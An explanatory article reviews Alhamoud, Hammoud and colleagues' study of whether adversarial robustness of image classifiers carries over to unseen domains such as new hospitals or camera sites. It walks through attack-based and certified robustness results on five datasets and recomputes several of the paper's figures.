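# Hasan Hammoud and colleagues on whether adversarial robustness generalizes under distribution shift

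## The question and the design of the study

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody has altered its input to fool it. It matters most where a wrong answer can do serious harm, as in medical imaging. Suppose that engineers train an image classifier to recognise tumour tissue on microscope slides from four hospitals, and harden it during training against tiny malicious changes to the images. A fifth hospital then installs the classifier. Its slides show the same kinds of tissue, but its laboratory stains and scans them a little differently. Will the classifier still resist malicious changes to images of these new slides?

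In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) used five image datasets to test whether robustness carries over to kinds of data absent from training. They reported that it does, both when robustness is measured by attacking the model and when it is proved mathematically. They also reported that the visual similarity between the old and new data does not predict how much robustness carries over.

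The "yes" needs some care, because "carries over" could mean that a hardened model is far more robust on new data than an ordinary model, or that it keeps the robustness it had on familiar data. The hardened models in this study did the first but not the second. In the attack experiments, the ordinary models had almost no robustness on any dataset, while the hardened ones lost between about a sixth and more than nine tenths of theirs, depending on the dataset.

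Before this study, researchers had mostly tested models built to resist adversarial attacks on images similar to their training data. A year after the first version of the study appeared, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) still objected in *OODRobustBench* that testing only on familiar data left nobody able to tell how robustness behaves when the data change.

### Two ways of measuring robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

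$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $\infty$ means that the budget limits the change to each pixel value, however many pixels the attacker changes. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most two steps, which a person would not notice. Alhamoud and colleagues used this budget for their main results and repeated the experiments at 4/255.

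Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Since an attacker can choose to leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy against a competent attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. A model that recognises few tumours in the new hospital therefore cannot be robust there, however it was hardened. When robust accuracy falls after a move, the fall combines losses on images that the model now gets wrong even without an attack and losses on images that it gets wrong only when attacked. The retained share, which is robust accuracy on the new data divided by robust accuracy on the familiar data, does not separate these losses.

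For a large network, nobody can compute the exact maximum in the formula, so researchers search for a good perturbation instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common search, shifts the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever it goes over. AutoAttack, the other attack in the study, combines several searches. A stronger attack might still fool the network on an image that withstood both, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure. Alhamoud and colleagues note that many defences that had seemed sound failed once other researchers designed more powerful attacks.

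A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size, the certified radius, can change the model's prediction for a given image, so it does not depend on the attacker's skill. Certified accuracy at a radius $R$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. This measure can understate robustness, since a prediction without a certificate may still be robust.

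The two measures in this study come from different classifiers and limit pixel changes differently, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. To obtain certificates, Hammoud and colleagues built a classifier that averages its predictions over many noisy copies of each image. Their certificates for pixel changes limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest change to one pixel. A certificate also covers only the changes specified in it, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of the security risks when users expect "guaranteed" robustness to cover more.

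### Domain generalization and transfer learning

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. Alhamoud and colleagues treat each kind of data as a domain, formally a joint probability distribution over images and labels. The distribution changes from one domain to another, but the set of possible labels (such as "tumour" and "no tumour") stays the same. The model is trained on source domains, and the target domain is used only for testing.

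Domain generalization is the task of training on several source domains so as to do well on an unseen target domain, with no retraining there. The aim is a low loss on the target, but the target is off limits during training, so the engineers minimise a stand-in. With $N$ source domains $S_1,\dots,S_N$, the stand-in is the average

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_n}\mathcal{L}(f(x),y).$$

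The inner sum averages the loss within each domain and the outer sum averages across domains, so a hospital with few slides counts as much as one with many. The formula does not include the target domain, so whether a low value of $\mathcal{E}$ goes with a low loss there is an empirical question. The study extends that question from ordinary accuracy to robustness.

Earlier work on moving robust models from one task to another had mostly concerned transfer learning, where engineers train a model on a large dataset and then retrain all or part of it on a smaller one for the task they care about. The labels usually change too, so a network first trained to name a thousand kinds of object might be retrained to classify flowers. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained networks (networks trained on images perturbed to fool them) were more accurate after retraining than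 ordinary networks. Utrera and colleagues linked this advantage to a greater reliance on shape, and Deng and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for the advantage. Shafahi and colleagues had studied whether robustness itself remains after retraining.

All of these results assume that someone has data from the target domain and may train on it. Alhamoud and colleagues chose the stricter setting, without such training, because that assumption often fails. A deployed model may encounter too many new domains to retrain for each one. In hospitals, privacy also limits the sharing of patient data, which makes it harder to retrain a model at each new site. A benefit that depends on retraining may not appear without it, and in the attack experiments hardening did not raise clean accuracy on the target domains.

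### The five datasets

Four of the datasets come from DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalization that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021. The fifth, Camelyon17, comes from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts that arise in practice. The five datasets differ a good deal in what counts as a new domain.

PACS is named after its four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The same kinds of object (dogs, horses, guitars and so on) appear in each, and only the style changes, though sketches lack colour and most texture. OfficeHome similarly shows everyday objects as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, but it has many more categories. VLCS contains only photographs. Its domains are four older research collections, which differ in how their makers chose and framed the pictures.

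TerraIncognita consists of photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four fixed locations. The style is constant, but almost everything else varies, including the background, lighting, angle and how often each species appears. Camelyon17 consists of small crops from tissue slides prepared at five hospitals, and the model must decide whether the central 32-by-32-pixel patch of each crop contains tumour.

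The clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained model roughly shows how hard each shift is without an attack. Alhamoud and colleagues report the figures below.

| Dataset | Domains | Clean accuracy, source | Clean accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art, cartoon, sketch | 94.7% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product, photo | 77.1% | 58.9% |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 84.3% | 74.6% |
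| TerraIncognita | four camera locations | 86.7% | 44.1% |
| Camelyon17 | five hospitals | 97.5% | 93.6% |

The model loses almost half of its accuracy when the camera moves to another wilderness location, but much less when the images change from photographs and paintings to drawings. Camelyon17, the dataset closest to the hospital case, has the mildest shift of the five. A good result on it is encouraging for tissue slides from a fifth hospital, but it would be rash to extend that result to a shift as severe as the one between camera locations in TerraIncognita.

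### The procedure

For the DomainBed datasets, the authors used a leave-one-domain-out procedure, which Alhamoud and colleagues describe most clearly in a short workshop version of the paper. They trained on $N-1$ of a dataset's $N$ domains and tested on the remaining one, then repeated this with each domain as the target and averaged the results. For PACS, which has four domains, this means one model is trained without sketches, another without cartoons, and so on. For Camelyon17, they describe training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth.

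The averaging keeps the tables short, at a price. A single target figure for PACS may combine an easy move with a hard one. The standard deviations beside the averages do not help, since they record how far results varied between repeated runs with different random seeds and not how far one target domain differed from another. (The main table rests on four runs, although the workshop text also gives the number as three.)

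The authors selected their models using source data only. They set aside part of that data as a validation set, kept the model with the lowest average loss on it, and then tested that model on the target with no further adjustment. Training a network involves many choices, such as when to stop, and making them by looking at target results lets information about the target leak into the model. The authors' procedure imitates the situation of a hospital that buys a finished classifier, where the developers had to make every choice before seeing the hospital's slides.

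Every model in the attack experiments was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. The models had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The certificate experiments used the same network and, for comparison, a newer and larger one called ViT-Base. These experiments covered only two datasets, PACS and Camelyon17, so the evidence for certificates is narrower than the evidence from attacks.

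Because the network is pretrained on ImageNet, the four domains of PACS are not equally "unseen" when they serve as targets. ImageNet consists largely of photographs, so the network has already trained on many images similar to the PACS photographs, though not on those particular pictures. It has not trained on a comparable number of sketches. Starting from ImageNet is nonetheless normal practice in this field and resembles what a real developer would do.

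Researchers have proposed many special training methods for domain generalization, but the authors used none of them in their main experiments. On the advice of DomainBed's creators, they took the simplest method as their baseline, which is to minimise the average loss over the source data, and then added hardening to it. This makes the effect of the hardening easy to isolate, but leaves open whether a method designed for new domains would preserve more of the robustness.

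### Authorship and versions

Kumail Alhamoud and Hasan Hammoud, equal first authors, wrote the paper with Motasem Alfarra and Bernard Ghanem. All four were then at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, where Ghanem supervised Alfarra's doctorate.

Alhamoud and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 29 September 2022 and revised it in January and November 2023. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2023 and gave it a Featured Certification, a distinction for selected papers. A short version went to a workshop at ICCV 2023, a computer-vision conference, and the 2024 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, included a poster on the work. The code is public, but it defaults to ten attack steps during training, whereas the preprint gives five, so the settings are worth checking before a rerun.

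Versions of the paper differ on how hardening affects clean accuracy at the unseen hospital. In an early text for a workshop at the AAAI conference in February 2023, Alhamoud and colleagues attacked with PGD alone and with larger budgets, from 8/255 to 32/255. In that version, hardening raised clean accuracy from 94.05% to 95.28%. In the fuller preprint, it lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 93.56% to 91.41%, and they changed the claim in the abstract from an improvement in accuracy on clean images to a "minimal effect" on it.

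A bigger discrepancy concerns the ordinary model at that hospital. Its robust accuracy was 82.03% in the early text but is below 1% in the preprint, where the attack budget is only a quarter of the smallest one in the early text. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the two figures cannot both describe the same model under equally effective attacks. The preprint does not explain the change. Its figure is more believable because PGD and AutoAttack agree on it and ordinary models also score close to zero on the other four datasets.

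## Robustness measured by attack

Alhamoud and colleagues used adversarial training to make their classifiers more robust to attack. In the original form of the method, the model trains only on images perturbed to fool it, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. The study used two variants that try to limit this drop by also training on clean images.

### Two training objectives

PGD augmentation gives the network each training image in a clean and an attacked version and minimises a mixture of the two losses:

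$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image after five steps of PGD. The attack targets the network in its current state, so the perturbations change as training goes on. The authors set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives both versions equal weight. (Their printed formula averages over the target distribution, but the text makes clear that the models trained on source data only.)

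The other method, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the version that Alhamoud and colleagues used, it minimises

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x+\delta))\Big],$$

with $\beta=3$. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its own output on the clean one, and the correct label plays no part in it. A network that gives the same wrong answer with and without the attack does well on this term. Raising $\beta$ therefore buys stability, possibly at the expense of correctness.

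Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that a classifier's accuracy on clean data can be very different from its robust accuracy. Points on a line carry one of two labels, which alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that learns the stripes makes no mistakes on clean data, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. This constant classifier is a useful baseline for some of the results below, although photographs of dogs and guitars are not arranged in such stripes.

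### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

A model that trains against PGD and then withstands PGD may have learned only to block that attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons why PGD can fail against a model that is easy to fool. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is extremely confident, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predictions.

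AutoAttack runs four searches. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, without gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four searches fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

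On the four DomainBed datasets, the hardened models' PGD and AutoAttack scores at 2/255 never differ by more than about three points, which is evidence that the hardening does more than defeat PGD. In four of the sixteen comparisons, the AutoAttack score is slightly higher, which should not happen when a stronger attack is run on the same model and images. These four gaps are all below one point and may reflect different samples of test images. AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on Camelyon17, because the scale-free loss uses the scores of at least four classes and this dataset has only two. A reduced version may be somewhat weaker.

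### The results at a budget of 2/255

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for models trained with PGD augmentation, with the ordinarily trained model for comparison.

| Dataset | Hardened, source | Hardened, target | Retained share | Ordinary, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75% | 0.3% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 65% | 0.0% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 80% | 0.0% |
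| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 7% | 0.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 73% | below 1% |

Even on source data, none of the ordinary models trained on the DomainBed datasets gets more than 1.6% of its answers right under attack. Hardening a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons therefore gives it real protection on sketches, which it never trained on. In this sense, four of the five datasets support Hammoud and colleagues' conclusion that robustness generalizes.

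Robustness does not transfer to new camera locations in TerraIncognita. Robust accuracy falls from 52.9% to 4.0%, or from 58.6% to 5.5% with TRADES. The dataset has ten classes, so a program that always predicted the most common class at a location would be right at least 10% of the time, and no perturbation could change its answer. Under attack at a new location, the hardened models are less accurate than that. Alhamoud and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the caption to these results that robustness "overall" transfers to the target distribution.

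The hospital result is less impressive by the same measure. With two classes, a program that always gives the more common answer, without looking at the slide, is right at least half the time. The robust accuracy of 61% at the unseen hospital is not far above that, though it is much better than that of the ordinary model, which an attacker can make wrong almost every time.

When the budget doubles to 4/255, the share retained under PGD augmentation falls to 68% on PACS, 60% on OfficeHome and 76% on VLCS, and stays at about 8% on TerraIncognita. These models were also trained against the larger budget, so they were not tested on a stronger attack than they had been trained to resist.

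### Two sources of lost robustness

Robust accuracy $R$ is the product of clean accuracy $C$ and a surviving share $s$, the share of correct answers that survive the attack. The paper does not divide its losses in this way, but its figures are enough to do so. If the subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target, the loss splits exactly into

$$R_S-R_T=(C_S-C_T)\,\frac{s_S+s_T}{2}+(s_S-s_T)\,\frac{C_S+C_T}{2}.$$

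The left-hand product is the loss from lower clean accuracy, and the right-hand product is the loss from answers becoming easier to overturn. On PACS, clean accuracy under PGD augmentation falls from 92.8% to 75.3% and the surviving share from 82% to 75%. Lower clean accuracy accounts for $17.5\times 0.786\approx 13.8$ of the 19.3 points lost. The same calculation for every dataset gives the following.

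| Dataset | Clean accuracy, source to target | Surviving share, source to target | Points lost through clean accuracy | Points lost through survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% to 75.3% | 82% to 75% | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% to 52.2% | 73% to 65% | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| VLCS | 79.7% to 69.2% | 74% to 68% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% to 27.5% | 74% to 14% | 19.4 | 29.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3% to 91.4% | 87% to 67% | 3.0 | 19.3 |

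On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, most of the lost robustness comes from the familiar problem of recognising objects in a new kind of picture. When the hardened model does recognise the object, its answer is nearly as hard to overturn as before. Better clean accuracy on the target would recover much of the lost robustness, provided that the share of correct answers that survive attack did not fall.

Camelyon17 shows the opposite pattern, and it is the more worrying one. At the familiar hospitals an attacker can overturn about one correct answer in eight. At the new hospital it is one in three, although clean accuracy has dropped by only four points. Suppose that the new hospital checks the classifier on its own labelled slides before using it. It finds 91% accuracy, close to the developers' figure, and has no hint that a fifth of its slides have lost their protection. Only an attack on its own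 images would show this. (Certificates on Camelyon17 also weaken more than on PACS.)

Zhang and colleagues had already separated the two effects by writing robust error as natural error plus boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. By this count, natural error accounts for 17.5 of the 19.3 points on PACS and 3.9 of the 22.3 on Camelyon17, so the conclusion for both datasets stands. On TerraIncognita, the additive count attributes 44 of the 49 points to natural error, while the product attributes most of them to survival. They differ because the additive count treats every image that the model no longer recognises as a loss of clean accuracy, even if an attacker could have changed the prediction anyway. Clean accuracy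 and survival both collapse on TerraIncognita, so there is no unique way to divide the loss between them, and the split should not carry much weight.

### Source robustness as a guide to target robustness

Alhamoud and colleagues report that models that are more robust in the source domain are consistently more robust in the target domain. If so, developers could improve robustness on unseen data by improving it on the data they already have.

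At 2/255, the claim holds when comparing training methods. TRADES has higher source and target robustness than PGD augmentation on all four DomainBed datasets, with source gains of between 2 and 6 points. On VLCS the target gain is 5.7 points, well beyond the variation between runs. On PACS it is only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.6, so that comparison provides little support.

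At 4/255 the ranking on PACS reverses, with TRADES scoring 53.1% on the source against 66.4% for PGD augmentation, and 35.2% against 45.5% on the target. This still fits the claim, since the method with less robustness on the source also has less on the target. The likely cause is that clean accuracy under TRADES falls to 66.7% even on source data. On OfficeHome, TRADES is lower on the source (39.0% against 41.8%) but higher on the target (26.4% against 25.2%). This exception does not fit the word "consistently", but it does not refute the claim, because it is within noise given the standard deviation of 5.9 points on the TRADES source figure.

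Source robustness is a poor guide to target robustness across datasets. Under PGD augmentation, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita have nearly the same source scores, 52.3% and 52.9%, but their target scores are 34.0% and 4.0%. Developers can use the source score alone to choose between training methods for a given shift, but they need to know something about the shift to predict how much robustness will remain. The comparison within each dataset rests on very few models, although Li and colleagues later found a strong correlation between source and target robustness in a test of 706 models.

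### Clean accuracy on unseen domains

PGD augmentation gave lower clean accuracy on the target than ordinary training on every dataset, by 5.0 points on PACS, 6.7 on OfficeHome, 5.4 on VLCS, 16.6 on TerraIncognita and 2.2 on Camelyon17. TRADES lowered it further on three of the four DomainBed datasets and by about the same amount on VLCS. Alhamoud and colleagues describe the drop as small "in many scenarios", which is fair for the hospital data in Camelyon17 but not for the wildlife camera images in TerraIncognita. On PACS, the drop was only 1.9 points on the source, so measuring it on source data alone would have underestimated the drop on the target.

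This result surprised Hammoud and colleagues because others had found benefits in transfer learning. They attributed the difference to not retraining the models on the target. Robust features may be a better starting point for retraining even if they are no better without it. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. A test would require retraining the same hardened and ordinary models on the target and comparing them again.

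Camelyon17 was an exception in the early workshop text, where accuracy rose at the unseen hospital. The authors attributed this gain to a similarity between pixel perturbations and the differences among the hospitals' images. The gain disappeared in the later experiments, so their data no longer show an effect for that similarity to explain. The older abstract by Alhamoud and colleagues is still on the first author's website. Whether adversarial training can help when a shift resembles the perturbations remains an open question.

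Bird recordings offer some support for it. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that focus on a single bird. They then tested them, without retraining on the test sites, on continuous recordings from fixed microphones in the field, with wind, other noise and overlapping calls. The networks took spectrograms, which are images of sound, as input. To make them robust, the researchers used an extension of TRADES that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. They measured performance by mean average precision over species, where 1 is perfect.

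Hardening raised the average score on clean recordings across seven test sites from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a variant that compares sounds with learned prototypes. The largest gain came at a noisy site with many overlapping calls, where the variant's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Scores barely changed at a site where the ordinary networks already scored 0.68. Gains tended to be larger where the estimated shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for this form of hardening and 0.75 for a weaker form that attacks the network's internal representation. With seven sites, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

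These results show that adversarial training does not always harm clean accuracy under shift, but they do not show that robustness caused the improvement. When Heinrich and colleagues attacked the hardened networks' classifications with a tenth of the training budget, the better network kept only 15% of its performance, and at half the training budget both kept less than 1%. The perturbations seem to have worked mainly as a demanding form of data augmentation. The ordinary networks were trained with neither input nor weight perturbations, so the comparison cannot separate the contributions of the two to the gain. Heinrich and colleagues chose their training budget by its effect on field recordings from an eighth site, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues made every model selection choice on source data. All the budgets in the bird study apply to standardised spectrogram values, so they cannot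 be compared with 2/255.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give theoretical reasons to expect that training on adversarially perturbed data improves robustness to distribution shift in some cases and harms it in others. Their model of the data has a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious one, which agrees with it often in training but only half the time in testing. In a photograph of a water bird, the bird would be the core feature and the lake behind it the spurious one. Each feature has a separability, $m=\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean for one class and $\Sigma$ its covariance. The larger $m$ is, the more easily a classifier can tell the classes apart by that feature alone. The researchers fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb the data, fit a second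 classifier to the perturbed data, and compare the accuracy of the two on clean test data.

Alhamoud and colleagues' attacks limit the change to each coordinate. Such perturbations can improve accuracy under shift when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, they make the classifier rely on that feature more, and accuracy falls. The type of limit matters because these attacks move every coordinate by the full budget, however little the classifier uses it, and so reduce a weak feature proportionally more than a strong one. Attacks with a limit on their overall size concentrate on the features the classifier uses most, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains from them.

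Hardening reduced clean accuracy on the target most for TerraIncognita, by 16.6 points. This dataset looks like the unfavourable case, since each camera photographs the same background repeatedly and the animals are often small or half hidden. But a greater reliance on backgrounds can explain little of the loss, because accuracy also fell by 15.1 points on the source, where backgrounds were still a reliable cue. Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data with two features, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real images. A developer therefore cannot yet use the theory to predict whether hardening will help or hurt on a new kind of data.

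## Robustness proved by certificate

To prove robustness, and not just test it by attack, Alhamoud and colleagues used a method called randomized smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its usual form. The method takes any image classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and builds a "smoothed" classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in many copies of the image and runs $f$ on each copy. It then returns the class that $f$ predicts most often.

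Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation with an overall size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Overall size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1).

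The formula works because an attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ while the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. These probabilities are equal when $\|\delta\|=R$.

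Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Alhamoud and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower estimate, which leaves each certificate with at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. They also replaced $p_B$ with its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma=0.25$, a $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a radius of $0.25\times 1.28\approx 0.32$, and a $p_A$ of 0.7 gives $0.25\times 0.52\approx 0.13$.

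The simplification is exact for Camelyon17, which has two classes, but it can understate the radius for PACS, which has seven. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula gives no certificate when $p_A$ is one half or less, although the full formula may give one.

These radii are small compared with the attacks in the previous section. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 makes a perturbation with an overall size of about 3.0. When every value changes by the same amount, a certificate with radius 0.32 covers changes only up to about 0.2/255. The certificates therefore do not confirm the attack results, even for the same images.

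Smoothing is popular because it works with any network, including large ones. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls it the state of the art in certification, but says its main drawback is that each input requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. Cullen and colleagues note that many processors can share this work, which reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

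### Certificates for rotation, scaling and other deformations

A slightly rotated photograph can differ from the original in almost every pixel, so a certificate for small pixel changes gives little protection against rotation. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, solved this by adding the noise to the numbers that describe a deformation. To certify rotation, they rotate the image by many random angles and count the votes. If the angles come uniformly from the range between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the answer cannot change for any rotation $\theta$ with

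$$|\theta|\le\lambda\,(p_A-p_B).$$

With $\lambda=18°$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certificate covers rotations of up to 14.4° either way. Rotation and scaling each take one number, translation takes two, and an affine deformation, which can combine all three with shearing, takes six. DeformRS also covers smooth, ripple-like distortions, which it builds from a few low-frequency waves using the discrete cosine transform (DCT).

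These certificates are useful because the deformations they cover have few parameters. Alfarra and colleagues also certified arbitrary displacements of individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, 60% of the test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of 2. But moving a whole picture by two pixels displaces all 1,024 of its pixels, and that displacement has an overall size of 64. A certificate for arbitrary displacements therefore covers only changes that are hard to see. For rotations, however, they certified 39% of ImageNet test images against every angle up to 10° by smoothing over the rotation angle alone.

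### What can change on unseen data

The radius calculation uses only the votes on altered copies of one image, so a certificate for a sketch is as valid as one for a photograph, even if the network never trained on sketches. A certificate's validity therefore doesn't depend on generalization. On a new domain, though, the certified answer can be right less often and the radius can be smaller.

Suppose the smoothed classifier labels a sketch of a dog "horse", with $p_A=0.9$. The certificate then proves that no perturbation smaller than 0.32 can change this wrong label. Now suppose the classifier labels the sketch correctly, but less consistently than it labels a photograph, so that $p_A$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The certified radius then shrinks from 0.32 to 0.13. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss of certified robustness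 under distribution shift to the same two causes, wrong labels and smaller radii.

A different type of certificate does apply to new domains. In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) compute the highest average loss a model could have on any distribution within a given distance of its source data. They measure this distance between the network's internal representations of the data. The bound applies to average performance, not to attacks on single images, and a hospital must know how far its own slides are from the training data to use it.

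### Results on PACS and Camelyon17

On PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius of ResNet-50 under pixel perturbations was only about 6% lower on the target domains than on the source domains. Across the deformations, ViT-Base had a higher average radius than ResNet-50 on the target, but it also did better on the source, so this does not show that ViT-Base keeps a larger share of its robustness.

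Their curves of certified accuracy are somewhat optimistic because they show, at each radius, the best result over all the noise levels $\sigma$ that the researchers tried. A hospital would have to choose one $\sigma$ in advance, so its classifier would probably fall below the curve at some radii.

The 6% also depends on how the average treats wrong answers. Researchers usually count a wrong answer as a radius of zero, as Sun, Mehra and colleagues do in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021). Alhamoud and colleagues follow an earlier paper that uses this convention, but they describe their measure as the average radius "of correctly classified samples", which could mean they left out the wrong answers.

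The accuracy figures suggest that Hammoud and colleagues did not count wrong answers as zero when they averaged the certified radius. At a noise level of 0.25, the accuracy of their noise-trained networks falls from 91.4% on the source to 75.1% on the target, a relative fall of 18%. If wrong answers counted as zero, the average radius would equal the accuracy multiplied by the mean radius of the correct answers. For the average to fall by only 6%, the mean radius of the correct answers would have to be about 15% larger on the target. That could happen if the networks classified only the easy target images correctly, but it is unlikely.

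If the average does leave out wrong answers, counting them as zero would make the fall roughly $1-0.82\times 0.94\approx 23\%$ instead of 6%. This is close to the 25% of robust accuracy that hardened models lost under attack on PACS. The 23% is a rough estimate, but a better guide than 6% to how much certified robustness is lost.

Even with the usual convention, an average radius can mislead. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. If a classifier always gives the same answer, noise never changes that answer, so the radius on the images it gets right has no upper limit. They also find that existing training methods raise the average by making the classifier more robust on easy images and less robust on hard ones. They recommend reporting how $p_A$ is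 distributed over the test images. For a new domain, this would show whether every image had lost a little robustness or some had lost all of it.

The drop in certified accuracy under pixel perturbations was four times as large at Camelyon17's unseen hospital as on PACS, which Alhamoud and colleagues call "concerning". Under attack, correct answers also lost much more of their protection on Camelyon17 than on PACS. Certified accuracy under rotation, by contrast, hardly differed between the familiar hospitals and the new one. Tissue has no natural top or bottom, so a rotated crop looks much like any other, and this result is not evidence that robustness would transfer in images where orientation matters.

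### Learned invariance

Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the transfer on PACS to learned invariance, meaning that a network trained on noisy or deformed images learns to ignore the noise or deformation and still ignores it on a new domain. To test this, they compared the accuracy of networks trained with and without each alteration. The table shows some of their results, with the strength of each alteration given in the units of its parameters.

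| Alteration at test time | Source accuracy, without and with training on it | Target accuracy, without and with training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.25 | 60.3%, 91.4% | 52.7%, 75.1% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 23.6%, 86.4% | 21.2%, 68.7% |
| DCT distortion, 0.7 | 19.4%, 61.7% | 16.9%, 37.1% |
| Affine deformation, 0.7 | 36.0%, 63.5% | 28.4%, 42.1% |
| Rotation, 0.7 | 69.0%, 89.3% | 57.8%, 62.1% |

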